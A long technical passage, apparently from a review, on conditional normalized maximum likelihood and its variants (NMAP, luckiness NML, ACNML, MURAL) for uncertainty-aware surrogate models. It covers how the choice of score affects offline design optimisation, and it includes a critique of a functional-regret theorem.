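Zhou and Levine suggest restricting the refits to parameters within a certain distance of the trained solution, or penalising large weights. In the penalised version, called normalised maximum a posteriori (NMAP), each refit maximises the likelihood multiplied by a prior that favours small weights, and the normalisation is the same as before. In the logistic example, a stronger penalty on squared weights made the predictions less cautious, because the refits could no longer fit every label by making the weights large.

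For linear regression this is ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared length of θ to the squared error. The leverage becomes

h_λ = x′(X′X + λI)⁻¹x,

and the CNML formula otherwise stays the same, with the ridge prediction at its centre. The penalty acts like extra rows of data, one in each direction, with a score of zero. In a direction without real data, a component of length r adds r²/λ to the leverage. With λ = 0.01, a component of 0.1 adds 1 and a component of 1 adds 100, so the prediction again distinguishes slightly new inputs from very new ones. But λ alone determines how fast the caution grows in these directions. The training inputs contribute nothing to it, and a designer who sets λ too high will get narrow predictions in places that nobody has measured.

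"Luckiness" NML is named for the idea of accepting a larger regret when the data turn out to need unlikely parameters. Zhou and Levine treat it as another name for NMAP, but Bibas (2024) derives a different prediction under that name in a doctoral thesis, *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data*. Bibas's version multiplies the probability of each label by the prior weight of that label's refit before normalising. Labels that require large weights therefore lose probability, which moves the centre of the prediction towards zero.

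A small example shows the difference. Take a line through the origin, measurements of 2 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 3, a penalty of λ = 1 and noise of σ = 1. The ridge estimate of the slope is exactly 1. From Bibas's formulas, the predictions (mean ± standard deviation) are:

| New input x | Bayesian ridge | NMAP | Luckiness NML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ± 1.04 | 1 ± 1.09 | 0.90 ± 1.09 |
| 11 | 11 ± 3.5 | 11 ± 12 | 5.0 ± 8.5 |
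| 100 | 100 ± 30 | 100 ± 910 | 1.1 ± 100 |

The mean of the luckiness version rises at first and then falls back towards zero, so even an optimiser that climbs the mean would stop at a finite distance from the data. This helps only if zero is a sensible default. If the designer first subtracts the dataset's average score, a very strange protein gets an average prediction. If the raw scores are all negative and are left as they are, a prediction of zero would be better than any score in the dataset.

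Bibas tested the luckiness version on 50 public regression datasets. It had a lower mean squared error than ridge regression on 48 of them, but the median improvement was only 0.96%. The gains were larger on some tasks whose test data differed from the training data. When the models trained on red wines and predicted the acidity of white ones, the root-mean-square error fell from 0.994 to 0.732. On three other shifted datasets it fell by 0.25% to 4%, and on a control dataset without a shift it didn't change. These tests support moving predictions towards zero to improve accuracy, though none of them involved a search for high scores.

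One simulation in the thesis is less convincing. For inputs that lie entirely in directions without data, its ridge predictions range from −60 to 100, while the luckiness version predicts 0. In exact arithmetic, ridge regression also predicts 0 for such inputs, so the difference probably comes from rounding errors with a penalty of only 10⁻⁹.

### Minimum-norm solutions

An over-parameterised linear model can fit its training data exactly with infinitely many different parameter vectors. The minimum-norm solution is the shortest of these vectors, and the ridge regression solution approaches it as λ goes to zero. Bibas's thesis includes an analysis of the minimum-norm solution that first appeared in Bibas and Feder (2021), *Distribution Free Uncertainty for the Minimum Norm Solution of Over-parameterized Linear Regression*.

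It starts from how much longer the parameter vector must become to fit one more label. Let θ* be the minimum-norm solution for the training table and x⊥ the part of the new input that lies outside all the directions in the table. Fitting the label y exactly as well increases the squared length of the solution by

(y − x′θ*)² / ‖x⊥‖².

If y is 2 units from the current prediction and x⊥ has length 0.1, fitting y increases the squared length of the weight vector by 400. If x⊥ has length 2, the increase is 1. In the first case, any label other than the predicted one needs a much more extreme model, so the prediction deserves some confidence. In the second, many labels can be fitted with only a small increase, and the training data give little reason to prefer one of them.

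Bibas and Feder keep the regret finite by allowing only parameter vectors whose length is at most that of θ*. The CNML prediction then centres on the minimum-norm prediction. They prove an upper bound on the regret, which reduces to log(1 + h) when x⊥ is zero, with h computed over the directions that have data. The bound increases with the length of x⊥ and the size of the solution, and decreases as the noise grows, because noise also makes prediction harder for the genie.

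The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its caution. In one experiment, cosine curves with 10, 20 and 50 parameters all passed exactly through the same eight points. The norm of the minimum-norm solution was 295,552 with 10 parameters, 0.15 with 20 and 0.04 with 50, and the smallest model had the largest regret. A model with barely enough parameters needs huge weights to fit every point, while one with many can spread the fit across smaller weights.

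Shrinking the training sets of several public datasets produced the same effect. The test loss rose until there were as many training rows as parameters and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The regret and its upper bound also peaked there.

The regret also helped identify reliable predictions. On a naval propulsion dataset, the 80% of test inputs with the lowest regret had an average log loss of 1.12, compared with 1.8 for all test inputs. This was the clearest case among the datasets, and the test inputs came from the same source as the training inputs, so it is weak evidence about the distant inputs that an optimiser finds.

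### When the true function is outside the model class

Leverage measures uncertainty about a model's parameters, assuming the model has the right form. Its formula doesn't include the scores, so leverage is the same whether the model fits them well or poorly.

Suppose the true brightness is 50 + 10x − 2x², the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the laboratory has measured 200 proteins at each of the five feature values from −2 to 2. A straight line fits these 1,000 measurements well. With the noise averaged out, the line is 46 + 10x, which differs from the truth by at most 4 at the measured values. At x = 5.29 the leverage is only 0.015, because there are 200 times as many data as before. The line predicts 99 there, with a CNML standard deviation of about 10, but the true value is 47. An optimiser would move directly towards such inputs, and the regret would stay almost zero as it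 did so.

Estimating the noise from the residuals hardly helps. The curvature raises the estimate only from 10 to about 10.5, and this increase widens the predictions by the same factor everywhere, not just where the line is wrong.

More data make this worse. In *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (2024), Swinburne and Perez study surrogates for physics simulations whose outputs have almost no noise. No setting of the surrogate's parameters reproduces all of the simulator's outputs, yet Bayesian uncertainty about the parameters vanishes as the training set grows. When they fitted a quadratic to 100 points on a sine curve, even a Bayesian band of three standard deviations significantly underestimated the errors. CNML would hardly do better, because with three parameters and 100 points the average leverage at the training inputs is 0.03, so CNML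 adds about 3% to the assumed noise.

Swinburne and Perez propose a different set of refits. For each training point, they find the parameters that fit that point exactly and the remaining data as well as possible. They then take the range of predictions across a box that contains all these parameters. Because the refits use real labels, a model that fits badly produces a wide range. For a 1,596-parameter model of the forces between tungsten atoms, between 0.2% and 2% of held-out points fell outside the range, depending on the amount of training data. Those points came from the same collection as the training data, and a wrong model can still fail in new ways on other data.

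A wrong model class can go unnoticed because it may barely change the minimax regret. In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) let the data come from a broader family than the learner's class and measure regret against the best model in that class. Under certain regularity conditions, the minimax regret is about the same as if the truth belonged to the class. It depends mainly on how rich the class is and hardly at all on how much broader the true family is. This suits a learner that only needs to match the best model in its class, but in the brightness example that model is a line that is 52 points too high at x = 5.29.

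Fogel and Feder's "twice universal" prediction partly helps a designer who can't decide between several classes. It computes CNML separately for each class, takes the highest probability that any class gives to each label, and normalises once more. With k classes, this adds at most log k to the regret. In the brightness example, the quadratic class predicts about 47 at x = 5.29, with a standard deviation of 13. Combining it with the line puts roughly half of the probability near 47 and half near 99, at an extra regret of 0.68. The designer would then see that the data don't settle the question, but only because the quadratic was one of the classes considered.

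## Choosing the score that the optimiser climbs

An optimiser needs a single number for each input to rank two designs or follow a gradient, so the designer must choose how to compute that number from the CNML distribution. Some choices discard all the caution that the refits produced, and others can make an unfamiliar input score higher than a familiar one.

Fu and Levine let the designer choose an evaluation function g(y), and the optimiser maximises the average of g under the CNML prediction. They write that the search can then proceed "to any desired confidence level", but the scores they maximise are averages.

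### Four scores for the same protein

This example uses linear regression again, with noise level σ = 10 and a brightness scale from 0 to 100. One new protein has a least-squares prediction of 90 and another has 30. The table gives four possible scores for each protein at three values of the leverage h.

| Score | 90, h = 0.2 | 90, h = 3 | 90, h = 8 | 30, h = 0.2 | 30, h = 3 | 30, h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
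| CNML mean, labels unlimited | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CNML mean, labels from 0 to 100 | 86 | 66 | 54 | 30 | 42 | 48 |
| Equal average of the refits | 83 | 60 | 54 | 33 | 45 | 48 |
| 10th percentile, labels from 0 to 100 | 73 | 31 | 13 | 15 | 9 | 10 |

Bibas and colleagues found that when labels can take any value, the mean of the normalised distribution equals the least-squares prediction. An optimiser that maximises this mean therefore takes the same path as plain gradient ascent on that prediction.

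Limiting the labels to between 0 and 100 cuts off the tails of the prediction. As the leverage grows, the remaining distribution becomes flatter and its mean drifts towards the midpoint, 50. This happens even if the least-squares prediction keeps rising with distance, because the width of the CNML prediction grows with the square of the distance and eventually far exceeds the rise.

The equal average ignores the CNML probabilities. It takes the brightness that each refitted model predicts for the new protein and averages these predictions with equal weights. The refit with label y predicts (ŷ + hy)/(1 + h), so the average is

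(ŷ + hm)/(1 + h),

where m is the mean of the candidate labels. With m = 50 and h = 3, a prediction of 90 becomes (90 + 150)/4 = 60, and a prediction of 30 becomes 45. In the linear case only the mean of the label list matters, so the two labels 0 and 100 give the same score as forty labels spread evenly between them. The practical version of Fu and Levine's algorithm climbs an equal average of this kind, computed from an internal output of its refitted networks.

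The label has a 10% chance of falling below its 10th percentile. Of the four scores, only this percentile is pessimistic for both proteins at every leverage in the table.

### The midpoint effect

Both averages cautiously lower the score of the protein with a prediction of 90, but they raise the score of the one with a prediction of 30, which goes from about 30 to 48 only because the protein has become less familiar. A very strange protein can therefore outscore a familiar one when most measured proteins score about 20, regardless of the direction in which it is strange.

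How much harm this does depends on the label range and on where the search starts. If the range runs from the lowest to the highest measured score, its midpoint can't exceed the best measured score. Drifting to designs where the prediction is completely uncertain then lowers the score if the search started from the best designs, but raises it if the search started from ordinary ones. If the designer uses the full physical scale instead, and the best measured protein scores only 40, a completely uncertain prediction gets a higher score than every protein in the table. But if the range ends at the best measured score, the bounded mean can never predict an improvement on that score.

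A simple fix for the equal average is to choose labels with a low mean. With labels from 0 to 40, m is 20, and the protein with a prediction of 90 at h = 3 scores 37.5 instead of 60. The designer then explicitly chooses the value that the score approaches far from the data.

Another way to penalise spread is to use a concave evaluation function, which rewards each extra point of brightness less than the last. The function must curve sharply enough, though. Suppose the prediction for a strange protein is uniform from 0 to 100, while a more reliable prediction for another protein is 40 with a standard deviation of 10. Under g(y) = √y, the uniform prediction is worth as much as a guaranteed score of 44 and the reliable one as much as a guaranteed 39, so the optimiser still picks the strange protein. Under the more sharply curved g(y) = −exp(−y/10), the values are 23 and 35, so it picks the protein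 with the reliable prediction.

A percentile also has a fixed value when the prediction is uniform, as it is under complete ignorance. The 10th percentile is then a tenth of the way up the range. That is low enough in these examples, but it wouldn't be if most measured proteins scored 5.

A pessimistic score can make the search miss good candidates. At h = 3, the protein with a prediction of 90 has a 10th percentile of 31, so a protein with a reliable prediction of 50 would rank above it. If the linear model is correct, a new measurement of the first protein would fall below 64 only one time in ten, so the search would miss a large and fairly safe improvement.

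### Where the search stops

With a single feature we can calculate how far from the data each score lets the optimiser go. Let the surrogate be a line through the origin with a positive slope b, centre the candidate labels on 0, and let S be the sum of the squared training inputs. The leverage is then x²/S, and the equal average is

bx / (1 + x²/S).

The score is close to the prediction bx near the data and falls back towards 0 far away. It peaks at x = √S, where the leverage is 1 and the score is half the original prediction. With 1,000 training inputs of unit variance, S is about 1,000 and the peak is about 32 standard deviations from the centre. If those inputs are normally distributed, the most extreme is usually only a little more than three standard deviations out, so the score keeps rising until the optimiser is about ten times further from the centre than any training input.

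The next table compares this score with others. The noise level is 10, and the slope is either 1 or 5 points of brightness per standard deviation of the feature. The labels are unlimited, except for the equal average, which only requires its labels to have a mean of 0.

| Score | Peak with slope 1 | Peak with slope 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CNML mean | none | none |
| Bayesian 10th percentile, flat prior | none | none |
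| Luckiness NML mean, penalty λ = 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| CNML 10th percentile | 39 | 195 |
| Equal average of the refits | 32 | 32 |

The CNML percentile is bx − 1.28σ(1 + x²/S), which peaks at x = bS/(2.56σ). An optimiser climbing it therefore goes further when the slope is steep and well measured, whereas one climbing the equal average stops at the same point however strongly the data support the slope.

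The Bayesian percentile subtracts 1.28σ√(1 + x²/S) instead. Far from the data, this penalty grows only in proportion to the distance, as the prediction does, so the score keeps rising indefinitely if the slope is more than 1.28 times its standard error. The CNML penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it always outgrows the prediction eventually. CNML's excess width is therefore useful to an optimiser, although it somewhat increases log loss when the linear model is correct.

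Among the unlimited means, only that of luckiness NML falls back towards 0 far from the data. With one feature, it peaks at (S + λ)/√λ, according to the formula from *Beyond Ridge Regression for Distribution-Free Data* (Bibas and Feder, 2022). No choice of λ brings the peak closer than 2√S, which is 63 standard deviations in the example, and a penalty strong enough to bring it that close halves the slope.

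The move of 32 standard deviations is so large because a single feature with 1,000 measurements is an extreme case. With several features and labels centred on 0, the best equal average again lies where the total leverage is 1. For 100 uncorrelated and equally useful features and the same 1,000 measurements, that allows a move of only about 3 standard deviations in each feature. The superconductor data that Fu and Levine used have 21,263 materials and 81 features, for which the same calculation would allow about 16 standard deviations in each.

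The score also changes the direction of the search. Plain gradient ascent on a linear surrogate moves along the fitted weights θ̂, while the input with the best equal average lies along X′Xθ̂, which gives more weight to directions where the training inputs vary more. If two features have equal weights but variances of 100 and 0.01, plain gradient ascent moves equally far along both, but the input with the best equal average lies 10,000 times further along the first than the second.

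A designer who wants the search to stop earlier can count the imagined measurement as w ordinary ones. This multiplies the leverage by w in the equal average and moves the peak to √(S/w). In the one-feature example, stopping at 3 standard deviations requires a w of about 111. Counting the measurement w times is equivalent to dividing the training data's weight by w, which is consistent with the minimax argument.

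All these calculations assume that a straight line is the right model. In the earlier example with 1,000 measurements, the true brightness is 50 + 10x − 2x², which peaks at x = 2.5. The equal average for the fitted line, with a midpoint of 50, peaks at about x = 45. The optimiser would pass the true peak almost at once and continue through a region where the true brightness has fallen far below it.

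### The functional-regret theorem

The minimax guarantee of CNML concerns log loss, and an optimiser cares about scores. Fu and Levine try to bridge the gap with a quantity they call functional regret. For a prediction q, an input x and a label y*, it is

| E_q[g(y)] − E_p*[g(y)] |,

where E_q is the average under q and E_p* is the average under the model refitted with the label y*. Their theorem says that for the CNML prediction this difference is at most

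2 g_max √(Γ/2),

whatever the label, where g_max is the largest value of g and Γ is the minimax regret, log C(x). They present the result as a reason why an optimiser would find the model hard to exploit.

The theorem limits how far CNML can be from a refitted model, though, not from the truth. In the example of the straight line and the curved truth, the line predicts 98.9 at x = 5.29, where the true brightness is 47. The leverage there is 0.015, so a refit that includes the true score lowers the prediction only to 98.1. With a brightness scale that runs to 150, the theorem allows a difference of up to 26. CNML is within 1 point of the refitted model but 52 points above the truth. Fu and Levine add that the bound controls the error against the true function if that function belongs to the model class. The theorem doesn't establish this either, because one extra measurement doesn't turn a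 fitted model into the true one.

The bound is also uninformative where it would be most useful to an optimiser. Two averages of a score between 0 and g_max can't differ by more than g_max, and the bound reaches g_max when Γ is 0.5. In linear regression, Γ is 0.5 at a leverage of 0.65. With five proteins at feature values from −2 to 2, a straight-line fit reaches that leverage at a feature value of 2.12, barely past the last measurement.

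The proof also has a gap. It first bounds the difference in scores by the distance between the two distributions, then bounds that distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the average log-ratio between the refitted model's probabilities and CNML's. These steps are standard. The third step bounds the KL by Γ, which would follow if no refit gave a label more probability than that label's own refit does. But a refit maximises the likelihood of the whole table, so refitting with an extreme label can shift the model enough to give a moderate label more probability than the moderate label's own refit does.

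For example, suppose ten measurements with unit variance average 0, the model class is a normal distribution with unknown mean, and an adversary supplies 11 as the eleventh value. The refitted model has mean 1 and gives the label 1 a density of 0.40. Refitting with 1 as the eleventh value instead gives a mean of 0.09 and a density of 0.26 at that label. The CNML prediction is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.1, so Γ is log 1.1, or 0.095. The KL divergence from the model refitted with 11 to the CNML prediction is 0.42, more than four times as large.

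The final bound holds in this case. For scores between 0 and 1, it allows a difference of 0.44, and the largest possible difference is 0.37. The bound fails when the adversary supplies 22 instead, which makes the refitted mean 2. For a score that is 1 if the label exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.84 under the refitted model and 0.18 under CNML, a difference of 0.66.

The theorem is meant to hold for every label, even an absurd one such as a measurement 22 standard deviations from all the others. The faulty step also fails for less extreme labels. At a leverage of 0.2, the KL exceeds Γ once the label is four noise standard deviations (40 points on the brightness scale) from the prediction.

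In linear regression with unlimited labels and the plain score g(y) = y, the CNML mean differs from the refitted prediction by exactly h/(1 + h) times the distance between ŷ and y*, so the theorem isn't needed. If ŷ and y* both lie between 0 and g_max, this difference is at most g_max/6 at a leverage of h = 0.2, whereas the theorem's bound is 0.6 g_max. Neither result distinguishes overestimates from underestimates, although an optimiser exploits only overestimates.

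Even for log loss, the right definition of regret is unsettled. In *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, Fogel and Feder (2025) say that two NML variants, derived from criteria they had proposed earlier, can fail on simple model classes that are learnable from random data. They now favour the average over left-out points, which they had proposed as an alternative. For a choice among m outcomes without inputs, they prove that the smallest worst-case value of this average is about (m − 1)/N for N examples, and that adding one to each count achieves it to leading order. For a coin, this is Laplace's rule, which CNML also gives, so CNML stays close to optimal there under this criterion.

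### When the midpoint is an invitation

Kim and colleagues contrast a search that can take new measurements, which favours inputs that are both promising and uncertain because measuring them gives the most information, with an offline search, which usually avoids uncertain regions. The mean of a bounded CNML prediction can be used in either approach, and *MURAL* uses it to find promising, uncertain inputs.

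In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to reach states with a high reward. Here the user supplies examples of success instead of a reward function, such as states in which a robot has already lifted a ball to the right place. The experiments used 150 examples for each task. A classifier learns to separate these examples, labelled 1, from states that the agent has visited, labelled 0. The reward for a state is the probability of success that the classifier assigns to it. As the agent improves, the new states it visits are also labelled 0 and the classifier is retrained.

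A classifier trained by maximum likelihood is a poor source of reward. If trained to convergence, it can give nearly every unsuccessful state a probability close to zero, which leaves the reward too flat to guide the agent. Early stopping or a penalty on large weights smooths the reward but can make it misleading. In a spiral maze, for example, the agent may settle on the wrong side of a wall, where it is close to the goal in a straight line but far from it along the maze's path.

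*MURAL* uses the CNML probability of success instead. If every state has its own independent parameter, this probability is

(G + 1)/(N + G + 2)

for a state that appears G times among the successes and N times among the agent's visits. This is Laplace's rule again. A state that isn't among the successes gets 1/(N + 2), which is 0.5 before the first visit, 0.1 after eight visits and 0.01 after 98. The reward thus acts like the bonuses for rarely visited states that researchers already use to encourage exploration.

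This is the midpoint effect with the labels 0 and 1. Almost all familiar states have the label 0, so an unfamiliar state's score of about 0.5 looks attractive. The same score would look poor among familiar successes, because a state with nine successes and no failures gets 10/11, or 0.91. Whether CNML draws an optimiser towards unfamiliar states or away from them depends on whether the familiar labels lie below or above the midpoint. Attraction does little lasting harm here, because visiting a state that turns out to be a failure adds a label of 0 and lowers its reward.

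Real classifiers share parameters between states, so the reward for a state also depends on how closely it resembles the successful ones. When a robot arm had to pick up a ball, the learned reward rose smoothly towards the successful positions, even at heights the ball had never reached. The maximum-likelihood classifier had a sharp boundary there instead.

### One gradient step in place of a refit

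Exact refits were far too slow for this use. On one graphics processor, evaluating a single state took 15 to 21 seconds, so a training round of 1,000 new states would have taken four to six hours.

*MURAL* replaces the refits with meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. It builds two tasks from each of n data points. One is to fit the whole dataset plus that point labelled 0, and the other is to fit the whole dataset plus that point labelled 1. Meta-training then searches for starting parameters from which a single gradient step comes close to the solution of any of these tasks. To evaluate a new state, the method takes one such step for each label and normalises the resulting probabilities. This takes 0.008 to 0.009 seconds, which is 1,600 to 2,300 times faster than the exact refits. A training round takes 39 to 74 seconds.

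Two adjustments help the single step succeed. The first puts the queried state in every training batch, since most small batches from a large dataset wouldn't contain it, and reduces its weight to keep the overall objective unchanged. The second gives more weight to data near the queried state, which changes the objective. Distant data then constrain the refit less than CNML requires, so the classifier should be less certain than exact CNML would be.

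On the maze data, one step gave a fair approximation of the count formula, and more steps gave a closer one. The experiments still used one step because its rewards had a better slope towards the goal, which pure visit counts can't provide. Some of the approximation error therefore helped in this application.

### What the optimistic reward achieved

The experiments covered seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three tasks for a robot arm, a four-legged robot in a maze and a robotic hand that moves an object. The closest comparison was VICE, which also learns its reward from examples of success but trains its classifier by maximum likelihood. Across five random seeds, the CNML agent learned faster than VICE and often ended with a higher success rate than most of the other methods. It also beat agents given a general bonus for novelty, and matched or beat agents trained on a hand-written reward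 based on straight-line distance.

In other tests, taking the single gradient step without meta-training gave much worse results. So did using a classifier trained only on the visited states as a bonus added to an ordinary reward, so novelty alone doesn't explain the gain. In one maze the trained agent had visited only about 70% of the states, favouring those that brought it closer to the goal.

Scrambling a maze's coordinates, so that neighbouring states no longer resembled each other, left the classifier with little information beyond visit counts. The agent still solved the scrambled maze in most runs, though less effectively than it solved the original, and VICE did much worse.

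Another maze had goals on both sides of the start, but the user supplied examples only from the left. The right side held unlisted rewards that were closer to the start. VICE headed left and got stuck. The CNML agent also went left at first, but it kept exploring in both directions, found the unlisted rewards and then concentrated on them. This is a success for an explorer, but an offline optimiser with the same score would have gone to the unexamined side with no way to find out whether anything was there.

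### Choosing practice goals

Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Outcome-Directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation*, use the same meta-learned classifier to choose which states an agent should practise reaching next. Their method, OUTPACE, measures the uncertainty of a state as

1 − |p(0) − p(1)|,

where p(0) and p(1) are the CNML probabilities of the two labels. This is largest when both are 0.5. A second term favours states that resemble the desired outcome. With the default weight between the two terms, their sum is exactly twice the CNML probability of success. A measure designed to seek out uncertainty thus turns out to be the CNML mean again, and before the agent has found the desired outcome, the highest values lie at the edge of the explored region.

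The approximate CNML probabilities had numerical errors, so the classifier sometimes marked states near the starting point, or just inside the explored region, as uncertain even though the agent had already visited them. OUTPACE therefore adds a bonus for states that take many steps to reach from the start. The sequence of goals was unstable with the CNML term alone and often got stuck with the distance bonus alone. With both, OUTPACE was the only one of eight methods whose goals moved consistently towards the final target in all six simulated environments.

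The errors also matter for design, because an approximation that assigns uncertainty to the wrong inputs misdirects an optimiser whether the score rewards uncertainty or penalises it.

The same three researchers, Cho, Lee and Kim, then dropped CNML in *Diversify & Conquer* (2023). They train several classifiers to agree on the known data and disagree as much as possible elsewhere, then average their outputs. When one of two classifiers gives an unexplored state 1 and the other gives it 0, the average is 0.5, which is the value CNML is meant to give an unfamiliar input. The average needs only one pass through the network, whereas the meta-learned version of CNML computes gradients for thousands of states. They report that the new method outperformed earlier methods for choosing practice goals.

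## Replacing the exact refits in a neural network

Refitting a linear regression takes a single formula, but refitting a neural network takes more training, and CNML needs a refit for every candidate label of every input. Zhou and Levine timed predictions on one graphics processor for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10), each with ten classes. The table gives the seconds per input for an ordinary prediction, for their approximation, amortised CNML (ACNML), and for "naive" CNML, which continues training the network on the full dataset plus the labelled query. An epoch is one pass through the dataset.

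| Seconds per input | Digits, small network | Photographs, VGG16 | Photographs, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.004 |
| ACNML | 0.08 | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| Naive CNML, per epoch | 13.83 | 102 | 359 |

At the VGG16 speeds and with ten candidate labels, the predictions for a search that moves 128 designs through 50 steps would take 8 seconds ordinarily or 39 minutes with ACNML. Naive CNML would take more than a week, even with one epoch per refit.

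Like the meta-learned gradient step in *MURAL*, the faster methods search for refitted models close to the trained network. Staying close saves time and stops a flexible network from fitting every label perfectly, which would make the prediction uniform everywhere. Nearly all the tests use image classifiers, but a designer could apply the same methods to a surrogate that sorts scores into bins.

### Retraining only the last layers

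In *Deep pNML*, Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019) retrained only the last layers of the network. They first trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR10. For each test image and each of the ten labels, they then added the image to the training data with that label and trained the last block of layers and the output layer for ten more epochs, which came to 100 epochs per test image.

Accuracy stayed at 91.8%, but the average log loss fell from 0.194 to 0.167 and its standard deviation from 0.82 to 0.31. With the base-10 logarithms used here, a uniform guess among ten classes has a loss of 1. The smaller standard deviation means the refits mainly removed very large losses, as a minimax method should. The regret also identified reliable predictions, since the classifier was right on 99% of the test images in the lowest 70% by regret.

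The evidence on unfamiliar images is more limited. The regret separated CIFAR10 images from 100 photographs of house numbers and 100 images of random noise much more clearly than the network's highest class probability did. But nobody had searched for images that would fool the network, and an optimiser does something close to that.

Another experiment by Bibas and colleagues comes closer to what an optimiser does. They took 500 test images and shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that increased a different network's loss. The strongest shift reduced accuracy from 92% to 26%, and the refits raised it only to 27%. The refits lowered the average log loss from 3.22 to 1.72, which is still worse than a uniform guess. The average regret rose only from 0.15 to 0.33, which corresponds to a normaliser of about 2 out of a possible 10, even though the classifier was wrong on roughly three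 images in four.

Even the refits that used the true label classified only 53% of these images correctly. The fixed layers had probably already distorted the features, and retraining the last layers couldn't undo that. Bibas later proposed a defence that shifts the image slightly towards each candidate label, without changing the weights, and compares the resulting probabilities.

Retraining more layers doesn't always reduce the loss. On clean CIFAR10 images, the average loss was 0.203 without refits, 0.173 when the last two layers were retrained and 0.244 when all layers were. Fogel and Feder's "twice universal" combination of the three gave 0.168. The number of retrained layers thus limits the model class, and a designer has to choose that number or combine several choices.

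Noisy training data can also make the regret useless. In another test, the network memorised a training set in which some labels were random. The regret has a maximum of 1, and its average on ordinary test images, as opposed to unfamiliar ones, was 0.49 with clean labels, 0.81 when each label had a 20% chance of being random, and about 0.9 at higher noise levels. If a designer's measurements were similarly noisy and the surrogate memorised them, CNML could give nearly uniform predictions close to the data as well as far from it.

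### Replacing the training data with a Gaussian

Each refit maximises the log-likelihood of the training data plus that of the labelled query. Only the query term changes between refits, so ACNML summarises the training term once and reuses the summary.

By Bayes' rule, the log-likelihood of the training data plus the log of the prior equals the log of the posterior, apart from a constant. The posterior is the distribution over parameters after seeing the data. Zhou and Levine approximate it by a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters θ̂, with covariance matrix Σ. The refit with label y then becomes

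θ̂(y) = argmax over θ of [ log p(y | x, θ) − ½(θ − θ̂)′Σ⁻¹(θ − θ̂) ].

The second term penalises moving the parameters away from θ̂. The penalty is weak in directions where the training data leave the parameters uncertain and strong where the data determine them well. Because the posterior includes a prior, ACNML strictly speaking approximates NMAP, the version of CNML with penalised refits.

For each label, the algorithm starts at θ̂ and takes five or ten gradient steps, each multiplied by Σ so that the parameters move mostly in the uncertain directions. It then computes the probability of that label and normalises as usual. The amount of computation no longer depends on the size of the training set, and the designer doesn't need to keep the data after fitting the Gaussian.

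In linear regression with a known noise level, the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic in the parameters, so the Gaussian loses no information. With a flat prior, ACNML then gives the exact CNML prediction if the steps converge. For a neural network, the Gaussian describes only the neighbourhood of one solution, and retraining may end outside it. Zhou and Levine suggest combining approximations around several solutions in future work.

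### The influence-function argument

Zhou and Levine justify the Gaussian with influence functions, which statisticians use to estimate how a fitted model changes when one data point gets a little more weight. Suppose the training objective is the average log-likelihood of n rows, and the labelled query joins it with a small weight ε. For each unit of ε, the best-fitting parameters then move by

H⁻¹ ∇ log p(y | x, θ̂),

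where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. An ordinary row has a weight of 1/n, so

θ̂(y) ≈ θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ log p(y | x, θ̂).

This calculation uses only the slope of the query's log-likelihood and the curvature of the training loss at θ̂, so a Gaussian with the same curvature contains all the information the formula needs about the training data. When the training set is large, adding one row barely changes the parameters, so this local description should be accurate.

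Zhou and Levine adapt an existing theorem to show that the error in the refitted parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/n². If that error is at most δ for every label, and the log-probabilities change by at most L times any change in the parameters, then the log-probabilities of the approximate and exact CNML predictions differ by at most 2Lδ. The proof assumes that the training loss is smooth and convex with an invertible curvature matrix, and that the query's gradient and second derivatives are small compared with n. Neural-network losses aren't convex, and Zhou and Levine acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold for them.

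The influence formula requires the new row to have a small effect, which is a problem for design even in linear regression. There, the formula moves the fitted value at x by h times its distance to the new label, where h is the leverage, while an exact refit moves it by h/(1 + h) times that distance. At h = 0.2 the two fractions are 0.20 and 0.17. At h = 3 they are 3 and 0.75, so the influence formula overshoots the label and moves the fitted value four times as far as an exact refit. Normalising the resulting probabilities gives a standard deviation of 0.5σ, while exact CNML gives 4σ. The formula therefore makes the surrogate overconfident on the distant inputs that an optimiser tends to find.

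ACNML avoids this error by maximising the penalised objective instead of taking one influence step, but its updates have to converge. In linear regression, the step size of 0.5 that Zhou and Levine used in most of their image experiments would make the updates oscillate forever at a leverage of 3 and diverge at higher leverage. A classifier tolerates large steps better because its gradients are bounded. A designer who adapts ACNML to continuous scores should reduce the step size as the leverage grows, or solve for the refit directly.

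### Calibration on rotated and corrupted images

To measure calibration, Zhou and Levine sorted the predictions by confidence into 20 equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They compared ACNML with the single trained network and with Bayesian averaging, which averages the predictions of many networks drawn from the same Gaussian.

ACNML had a much smaller calibration error than either alternative on strongly rotated digits, but it was underconfident and had worse calibration on upright and slightly rotated ones.

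The second test took networks trained on clean CIFAR10 photographs and tested them on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at several levels of severity. ACNML had the lowest calibration error on the most severe corruptions. All methods had similar accuracy, so the refits mostly changed the network's confidence rather than its predicted class.

On the clean photographs, the method with the lowest calibration error varied. With VGG16, the error was 0.012 for ACNML, 0.028 for Bayesian averaging and 0.043 for the single network. With WideResNet, the errors were 0.012, 0.004 and 0.010, respectively. When Zhou and Levine built the Gaussian for VGG16 by a different method, ACNML had an error of 0.036 and Bayesian averaging 0.010. The approximation to the posterior can therefore matter as much as the choice between CNML and Bayes.

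The designer also has to set the width of the Gaussian. In the main photograph experiments, this width depended on the learning rate during training, so Zhou and Levine multiplied the query's weight by an adjustable factor. They chose the largest factor that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy or worsen the log loss on validation data. Choosing this factor is the same as choosing how many times, w, to count the imagined measurement. Data on familiar inputs can't determine how much caution is right on inputs far from the training data.

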